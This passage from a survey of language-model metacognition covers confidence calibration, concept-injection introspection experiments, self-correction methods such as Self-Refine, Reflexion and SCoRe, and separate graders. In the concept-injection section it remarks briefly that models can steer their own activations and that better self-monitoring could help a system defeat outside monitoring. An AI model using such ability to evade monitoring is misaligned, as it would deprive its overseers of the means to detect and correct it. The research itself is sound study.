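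This affects a comparison in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which contrasts M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence. Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes, so researchers can use them to measure confidence without asking the model. The higher token figures may not mean that models have better information about their answers than they put into words. They come from small models answering short factual questions, while the stated figures come mostly from much larger models on other tasks, and values near 1 would be expected if Cacioli's objection is right.

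Token probabilities are still informative. Cacioli measured them in four 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using thousands of trivia questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 0.85 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions.

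These figures were corrected after Cacioli found in July 2026 that the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. The earlier ranking of the four models no longer held after the correction. Many studies of confidence rely on automatic marking, and a marker that rejects correct answers from wordy models can make those models look bad at judging themselves.

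The number a model gives for its confidence depends partly on the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. The purchasing agent's 80% rule would rarely stop a model that rates its confidence this way.

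A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. The M-ratio rose for every model, including from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Dai and Wang compute $d'$ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection may apply to the ratios themselves. But meta-d′ also rose while accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement is probably real. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept choosing numbers near the top instead of using the whole range, which suggests that the numbers they choose most often partly reflect writing habits.

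Liu and colleagues report that several studies compared how unsure models sounded with other measures of their uncertainty, and found that even leading models mostly failed to express it faithfully. The match improved when instructions told a model that it had good metacognition, which suggests that part of the problem is putting information the model already has into words.

### Tests that don't ask for a number

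Animals can't say how confident they are, so researchers who study animal metacognition let them decline tests and check whether they decline the ones they would have failed. In 2025, the AI researcher Christopher Ackerman adapted this approach to language models, using games in which a model does better if it uses what it knows about itself, but gains nothing from having learned to talk about confidence.

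According to Liu and colleagues, Ackerman's games test whether a model can judge how likely it is to answer a question correctly and whether it can anticipate the answer it would give. Models managed both to some extent, but not in every setting. This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than a stated confidence percentage, because the model's choice in the game reveals its judgment. However, the choice does not show how the model reached that judgment. Recognising that a question is about an obscure subject would help the model, and an outside observer could do that just as well.

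*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) combines several approaches in one benchmark of 5,000 questions from eight domains, presented in five formats. In four of them, the model bets points on its answer, decides whether to skip the question, chooses between an easy and a hard question, or decides whether to pass the question to a tool or a person. In the fifth, it answers freely, and Wang looks for hedging in the text. The sixteen models tested ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model.

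Expected calibration errors varied widely, from 0.083 to 0.526. Wang also reports a "MIRROR gap" averaging 0.170 and mistakenly takes it as a sign of overconfidence. The gap compares a model's accuracy when betting with its accuracy when answering freely, and is calculated without using the size of the bets.

In MIRROR, Wang gave models 112 tasks that each drew on two domains and asked how likely they were to succeed. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, and none got more than 54% right. When a task required a skill without naming it, a model's confidence on the task was only weakly correlated with its accuracy at that skill, with correlations between 0.019 and 0.175 across eleven models. A model that is poor at arithmetic might therefore be as confident as a better one about a delivery schedule that depends on it. Agents mostly do tasks that mix skills, so measuring confidence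 on single questions probably overestimates how well they judge themselves.

### Injecting a thought

Researchers can test a model's confidence by checking whether its answers are right, but they normally have nothing to check against when a model describes what it is "thinking". Models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life, so they can produce convincing ones whether or not they have any access to their own processing.

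Lindsey (2026, first published in 2025), a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting the state that the model would have to report. A model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on similar text without them. The difference is a vector that roughly represents "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

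In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 performed best. They noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength, and they very rarely reported an injection when there was none.

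Another experiment tested whether a model can tell what it meant to write. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, which the injection had altered.

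The models could also influence their activations on request. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, the activations of every model tested moved towards the vector for aquariums. They still moved towards it, but less, when the models were told not to think about aquariums. Better self-monitoring could also help a system defeat outside monitoring.

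Other researchers have since repeated the injection test in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models often detected the injection but frequently named the wrong concept. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), although with so few trials the true rate could still be above 5%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) traces the signal through a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and finds that it appears in the middle layers and weakens before the output. The model may therefore detect more than its written answers show.

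The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 75.2% of the time with no background document in the prompt, but 37.9% with a document explaining how such introspection could work. A similar document helped the Qwen model. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable". These figures are all from models released in 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones.

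### Labels made from a model's own activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used a different test, borrowed from neurofeedback experiments, in which a person sees a live score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. Ji-An and colleagues computed a score from a language model's activations as it read each sentence in a set, then converted each score into one of two labels. They showed the model a series of labeled sentences, without telling it what the labels meant, and asked it to label a new sentence.

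The sentences described ordinary good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Some labels came from a classifier trained to detect wrongdoing from the activations, and others from the directions in which the activations varied most. Models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters predicted the labels better than chance, and could partly push their activations towards a given label when asked. They did this only for some directions, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

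Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation. A label computed from activations may also be obvious from the sentence. If the label mostly tracks whether someone behaved badly, a model can learn that from the examples without looking inward. To test this, they shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before training the classifier, so that its output still depended on the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell to about that of always guessing the more common label.

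They trained a simple classifier that used only the words of the sentence, before any processing by the model, and it matched or beat the models' own predictions for the directions of greatest variation. They got a similar result for a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held one belief relative to another. A classifier given just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

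So the neurofeedback results give no good reason to think that the models were reading their own activations, but they don't rule it out. The shuffled labels may have corresponded to directions that a model can't report on, even if it can report on others. Ji-An and colleagues already thought that models couldn't report on most directions.

### Is it introspection?

Concept injection avoids this problem because the injected concept appears nowhere in the text. Researchers still disagree about what the model detects. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must run through the model's internals rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the state as its own, so that it isn't just outputting the injected word. Lindsey says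 the experiments support this last condition only indirectly.

Singh and colleagues focus on that condition, which they compare to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp, where a program can examine its own workings. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations became unusually large could pass Lindsey's test, but few people would call that introspection.

Their best experiment disturbs the model in two ways. In some trials they injected a concept into the activations, as before. In others they left the activations alone and added a line such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt, which pushes the model towards the concept through ordinary reading. If a model can tell that someone has altered its activations, it should report an injection only when there is one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed Lindsey's original test, but they also reported injections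 when only the prompt had changed. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't distinguish prompt changes from injections. Gemma-3-27B failed in the same way.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026), which traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a concept injected into its activations. By default, a group of features in the model's later layers pushes it towards answering "No". When an injection disturbs the activations, features in earlier layers suppress this group, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same later ones. A separate mechanism names the concept, which would explain why models so often detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

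Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts just make a model more inclined to agree. If so, a single direction in the activations should explain which injections the model detects. They took the vectors for concepts that Gemma usually detected and replaced the part along the most likely direction with the same part of a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts mattered. In 23.3% of the pairs they tried from the easily detected concepts, the model detected a push from one concept towards the other and also the reverse push. A bias towards "yes" along a single direction could explain at most one of these detections.

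These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models have a kind of anomaly detector, and a circuit that responds to disturbances in many directions fits that description. Macar and colleagues show that the detector is real, internal and more complicated than a tendency to agree. Singh and colleagues show that it doesn't distinguish tampering from a strange prompt, at least in the open models they tested. They couldn't run their test on Lindsey's Claude models, which may be better at making this distinction, since they could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over the same words.

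An anomaly detector could still do the monitoring in a metacognitive system, but it is less useful to someone who wants to ask a model why it made a decision. The closest evidence that models can answer such questions comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same information. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues accept that these results are hard to explain from the input alone. But a model could predict its behaviour by running through the decision again, and it could report the weights because it had stored them as facts about itself. In both cases, it could do so without observing anything while it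 decides.

### Model size, post-training and long reasoning

Larger models usually do better on these tests. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.82 for the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 0.74 for the one with 30 billion. The most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were also the most introspective. But Liu and colleagues point out that the evidence on size comes mostly from very small models and from large ones whose makers don't disclose the size, with little in between. In one exception to the trend, Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, while the newer and smaller Qwen-3-32B did.

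Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to matter more for introspection than model size does. Macar and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the base model, the ordinary assistant, and the assistant after they removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
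|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model's reports are uninformative because it reports an injection equally often whether or not there is one. The assistant usually misses injections, but is right when it reports one. Macar and colleagues suggest that assistants learn during training to deny having thoughts, and that this hides much of what they can detect. Similarly, Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse.

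Macar and colleagues studied when a model gains the ability to notice changes in its own activations, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The ability was missing after the model had learned to imitate good answers, but appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. When they shuffled the pairs so that the preferred answer was random, the ability almost disappeared. It didn't depend on the subject matter, because training on pairs from any one subject produced it to some extent. Nobody has yet explained why preference training has this effect.

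The effect of post-training on confidence is less clear. Cacioli found that the base version of Llama-3-8B had more informative token probabilities than the assistant version on one set of trivia questions, and slightly less informative ones on another. On the first set, the difference was largest for questions about science and technology.

Long reasoning improves models' answers without reliably improving their self-knowledge. According to Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though the study covered only digit-manipulation tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. In an early version of MIRROR's test of combined tasks, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which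 doesn't reason at length, had almost the same error (0.511 and 0.513).

DeepSeek-R1 couldn't tell how long its own chains of thought were, according to a study by Marjanović and colleagues. But other researchers found that smaller models trained on R1's output had reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were.

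## When does a model's criticism of its own work improve the result?

Language models can partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model might be able to improve its answer by criticising and revising it. Usually, the model generates an answer, then criticises and revises it in a loop until a stopping rule applies. The criticism is a form of monitoring, and the revision is a form of control. For the glove order, the purchasing agent would reread its price comparison, notice that the case size is a guess, and redo the comparison.

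Having a model criticize and revise its own work improves the result in some settings and makes it worse in others. Much depends on whether the critic has information that the model didn't use when it wrote the answer.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write an answer, criticize it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step and no outside feedback. The feedback prompt includes the answer, along with examples of feedback that identifies particular words or lines and proposes changes to them. For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback was to use the formula N(N+1)/2. The revision prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback. The process runs for at most four rounds, ending sooner if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough.

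Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticize and revise their own work on seven tasks, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's revised dialogue responses beat its first ones in 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its accuracy in school mathematics barely changed, though, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

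Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which a model's revision of its own work had failed, and attributed nearly all of the failures to the model's feedback. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and suggested a bad fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

Reflexion gives an agent several attempts at the same task. In the design by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a note about what went wrong. The actor reads the note before trying again. (Notes that help with later, different tasks are a separate subject.) Unlike Self-Refine, Reflexion mostly had outside feedback, and the kind varied by task:

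- For questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the experimenters compared each attempt with the correct answer and told the agent whether it was right.
- For household tasks in a text-based simulator, the simulator signalled when the agent had finished. A simple rule started a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.
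- For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its program against them.

With the simple rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. Shinn and colleagues reported gains over strong baselines of 22 percentage points on these tasks and 20 on the Wikipedia questions. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion scored 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it scored 77.1%, slightly below GPT-4 alone at 80.1%. The likely reason is that the model's own tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of programs that passed all of them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

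Reflexion tests the parts of its method separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests but no written reflection it still solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing working code. Eight points is only four problems, so the exact size of these differences means little. But the pattern fits the mathematics result in Self-Refine, where the model also had nothing to check its work against.

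### Without the correct answers

Several early successes depended on information that a deployed system wouldn't have. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that some experimenters, including Shinn and colleagues, had used the correct answers to end the loop of criticism and revision as soon as the model got a question right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with this rule, then ran it again and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

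| Model and test | First answer | Loop ends when the answer is correct | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step factual questions | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

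The first rule can't lower accuracy, because the model never revises a right answer. The rule also reveals a lot about the right answer on the common-sense test, which is multiple choice with five options. GPT-3.5 fixed about 57% of its wrong answers there, while random guessing among the remaining options would fix 50% in two tries.

When the model had to judge its own answers, accuracy fell in every row. Llama-2's accuracy in school mathematics fell even further, from 62.0% to 36.5%. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, or 100 for the factual questions, so the smaller drops could be noise. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the request for criticism on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy on either test. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its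 answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of Self-Refine's tasks, which was to write a sentence using up to 30 given words. The feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did, so some of the apparent benefit of self-criticism came from clearer instructions. With the original prompts, the feedback loop raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the better explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any feedback, and the loop then lowered the score to 75.1.

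Self-Refine's gains in dialogue are compatible with these findings. A chat response has no single correct version that revision could spoil, and a dull reply is probably easier to notice than an error in a calculation.

### Fixing and spoiling

Revision changes accuracy in two ways, by fixing wrong answers and by spoiling right ones. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then the change in accuracy is

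$$\Delta=(1-a)\,f-a\,s$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Revision then fixes 6 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so the score falls to 78, even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to be fixed as a right one is to be spoiled.

Revision raises accuracy only if the fixing rate divided by the spoiling rate, $f/s$, is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy before revision. At 80% accuracy, the fixing rate must be more than four times the spoiling rate. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times the spoiling rate, so a reviser that spoils 6% of right answers will lower accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. As models get better at a task, revision becomes harder to justify unless they also get much better at leaving right answers alone.

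Zhang (2026) uses this formula in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* to analyse 29 models with public weights. Two Llama models show how much starting accuracy matters. Each fixed 35% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones on school mathematics, but still gained 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4%. Llama-3.1-70B changed just 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones on a reading test, but lost 1.1 points because it had started at 89%. A model with the smaller model's two rates would lose accuracy if it started above about 65%.

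The 25.5-point gain also needs some caution, because the first score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 85% on a version of the same test, using single answers with the working written out, from models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The second pass may have helped mostly because the first was so poor, as with Self-Refine's 30-word sentences.

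Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and test. The procedure varied between models, so this is only a rough guide to how often revision lowers accuracy. In a more controlled comparison, 11 models revised the same first answers on the reading test under five different instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and pushing the models harder to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

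Studies that report only successful corrections can mislead for the same reason. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) prompted models with 8 billion parameters to plan, monitor and evaluate their work, and found three times as many successful self-corrections. That raises accuracy only if the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones grows by less. An agent can also revise only the answers most likely to be wrong, but it must then decide when checking is worthwhile.

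### Training a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues tested models without specific training in self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to correct itself, using a method called SCoRe. Before this training, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt but 41.4% after revising, because it fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right ones to wrong ones.

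Simpler training methods did little to improve how models revise their own answers. Kumar and colleagues paired a model's wrong answers with right ones and trained the model to imitate the corrections. Revising then raised its score by 1.8 points. The model had learned to make small edits or none. It had also learned from a fixed set of old mistakes, and was worse at correcting the new ones it made as training changed it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts had a similar result, since a model can get full reward by answering as well as possible the first time and then repeating that answer.

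SCoRe makes that shortcut less attractive. In the first stage, the model earns reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to revise. In the second stage both attempts earn reward, and the second also gets a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one incurs an equal penalty, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing extra.

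After training with SCoRe, the model got 60.0% of answers right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It now corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed only 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, so most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. In programming, a model trained with the same method improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts without seeing any test results.

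This was a real change from 2023, but a modest one in mathematics. When Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of training to improve a single attempt, the model reached 61.8%. Training it to self-correct instead gave a score 2.6 points higher, but required a second attempt. They trained the model to revise its answer only once.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains models to judge their own solutions. Even small models judged them much more accurately after training and got better at catching errors partway through their reasoning. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* lists large-scale training and reliable external feedback among the conditions under which self-correction works.

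### Checking without a request

Reasoning models criticise their work without a separate prompt, because training leads them to write many checks into their chains of thought. Kang and colleagues found that the checks after a first candidate answer rarely change it.

When models check intermediate steps, they also mostly confirm them. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label every step in mathematical reasoning by four models with public weights. Often a third or more of the steps were reflective. For Qwen3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, 40% to 58% of these reflective steps rechecked an earlier result. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks found nothing wrong. They then built a system that looks up similar past rechecks and prompts the model to move on if those were unnecessary. This cut the generated text by up to 20.3% with about the same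 accuracy.

Even if only 5% to 15% of rechecks find an error, they may still be worthwhile if the model makes enough of them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports an average of 19.1 checks partway through the reasoning in each chain of thought, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. If Long and colleagues' rates applied to those 19 checks, the model would correct itself between one and three times per problem. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies define checks differently. *ReasoningFlow* also finds that the corrected steps are more likely than the originals to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Kang and colleagues' count leaves out these corrections.

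Models don't seem to check their work most when checking is most needed. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones, as did Long and colleagues. A system that monitored its own uncertainty well should reflect more on the harder problems.

Kang and colleagues also tested how training on text with a lot of checking affects a model. They took correct solutions written by reasoning models, cut them off after one to six candidate answers, and trained two ordinary models on equal amounts of text from each cutoff. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem. Examples of checking may therefore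 be useful in training even when the checks don't change the answer.

### A different model as the critic

A model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by having small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker read the competing solutions and chose between them. The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model. Both checkers received the same solutions and prompt, and the rule for choosing was the same. They also let the larger model judge freely, without the structured form that the other checks required.

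| How the answer was chosen | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Engineering entrance exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Same model, structured check | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model, structured check | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Larger model, free judgment | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Correct answer chosen whenever available | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

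Changing the checker turned a loss into a gain on all three tests. The reason is how strongly a checker's approval indicates that an answer is right. On a development set of school problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. Overturning a three-to-one vote is therefore justified only if the checker is at least about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The small models were only 1.6 times as likely to approve their own right answers as their wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio on school mathematics was 47.5.

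The small models often looked at the relevant fact and still misread it. In one problem, a woman earns an extra $4 for each lawn she mows after the first four. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her $4 for every lawn.

The small models checked answers in a separate call with the vote counts hidden, and this was evidently not enough. The larger checker, gpt-oss-120b, differed from them in size, model family and having reasoning training, and Agrawal and colleagues can't say which of these mattered. They also didn't measure how often gpt-oss-120b would have been right answering the problems itself. If it would have scored higher than every row of the table, there would be little practical reason to have it grade a weaker model's work. It had also helped select half of the problems, but its advantage held on the other half.

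Companies now sell separate graders as part of their agent services. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called outcomes, in which the user writes a rubric, a list of what a good result must contain. A grader works in its own context window, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. It compares the agent's output with the rubric and identifies what needs to change, and the agent tries again. In Anthropic's own tests, agents using outcomes succeeded up to 10 points more often than agents in a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success rose by 8.4% for producing Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files.

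These figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks, the starting success rates or the extra cost, and "up to 10 points" is the best case. It also doesn't say whether the standard loop received the same rubric. If it didn't, some of the gain may come from clearer instructions, which was the problem with Self-Refine's 30-word sentences. The grader may well help, but hiding the agent's reasoning from it is only one possible explanation for the gain.

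### Running the work

Running a program gives a model information that it can't get by rereading the code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers rebuilt the computer's state at the point where each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare what the agent concluded from its own checks with whether the solution worked.

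The agents checked their work after 99.5% of first solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors detected, so they detected and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong first solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

Despite the missed errors, success rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. In the formula's terms, the agents started with many wrong solutions to fix and seldom raised false alarms about right ones. But the gain probably overstates the value of checking. An agent that expects to test its work can start with a rough version, so its first solution may be worse than if it had only one chance.

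The agents also chose what to test, and a model that has misunderstood a task can write tests with the same misunderstanding. This happened with Reflexion on MBPP. It would also happen if the purchasing agent tested its price formula on a case of ten boxes when the case actually holds six. The test would pass because it would only check the arithmetic.

Luo and colleagues found that training can improve these checks. They had a stronger model test and repair a smaller model's solution, then trained the smaller model on those tests and repairs. This raised the success rates of three models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on the stronger model's complete solutions helped less, by 4.5 to 8.6 points. As with SCoRe, it helped that the model learned from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

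### The same budget spent on independent attempts

Criticising and revising an answer takes several calls to a model. A user could spend the same money on several independent answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Self-criticism may therefore improve on a single answer and still be a worse use of the budget than self-consistency.

Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers, with a simple vote among the same number of independent answers. On school mathematics, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

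Madaan and colleagues compared Self-Refine's output with four independent drafts from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred it to all four. But each round of Self-Refine takes two model calls, so several rounds take more calls than generating four drafts.

The evidence for Reflexion is somewhat better, because Shinn and colleagues also let the ordinary agent retry. On the Wikipedia questions, the ordinary agent never corrected an answer it had got wrong the first time, while the agent that wrote reflections corrected many. In the household simulator, the ordinary agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the reflective agent kept improving. The written criticism seems to have helped beyond allowing extra attempts. But the agent criticized its Wikipedia answers after the experimenters had told it they were wrong, and each reflection took an additional call to the model.

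Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem from a model trained with SCoRe to revise its own answers. Taking a vote among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Making 16 attempts, revising each once and then taking a vote raised it by 10.5 points. Without the training, the model spoiled far more answers than it fixed, so its revisions would probably have made the vote worse.

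Separate graders still haven't been compared with voting over more answers when both use the same amount of text. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, free judgment by the larger model added between 21% and 69% to the text that the models had to read and write, and they didn't test what more votes would have achieved with that extra text. But the fourth answer improved the vote by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more answers would have been unlikely to match the grader's gains of 5.6 to 12.7 points.

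Voting requires answers that can match, so it works for a number but not for a report or a long program. For those, someone or something has to pick the best version, which brings back the problem of judging quality. Voting also can't fix a mistake that every attempt shares. Nine independent price comparisons would all lead to supplier B if they all assumed ten boxes to a case. On the entrance exam problems, the small models' four answers rarely agreed, but when they did, they were wrong 46.2% of the time.

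## Can an agent use its self-assessment to decide when to continue, check, ask or stop?

A model's confidence can be informative without affecting what the model does. An agent that focused its checking on the answers it was least confident in could check less and still catch more mistakes. But models don't reliably turn their confidence into decisions like this, so researchers have built controllers that do it for them.

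### Confidence that doesn't change the effort

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before working on each problem, a model rated its confidence that it knew the answer from 0 to 1. After answering, it rated how likely its answer was to be right. For each model, the researchers compared the 30% of problems it rated lowest with the 30% it rated highest.

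Accuracy generally rose with confidence, especially with the rating given after the answer. Cao and colleagues measured effort as the length of a model's reasoning on a problem divided by that model's average. They found no consistent pattern between confidence and effort, although a model that acted on its doubts should reason for longer when its confidence is low. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, while several models with public weights wrote more.

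The title is therefore a little unfair to Anthropic's models. Length is also a crude measure, because thinking longer about a hopeless problem has little value, and a well-controlled model might stop early. But there is no obvious reason for a model to think longest about the problems it is most confident about. Liu and colleagues cite another study, by Li and colleagues, in which reasoning models struggled to use the information they had about their own performance.

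### A controller that decides when to retry

Cao and colleagues then built a controller, which they call a metacognitive harness, around Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works as follows:

1. The model rates its chance of knowing the answer.
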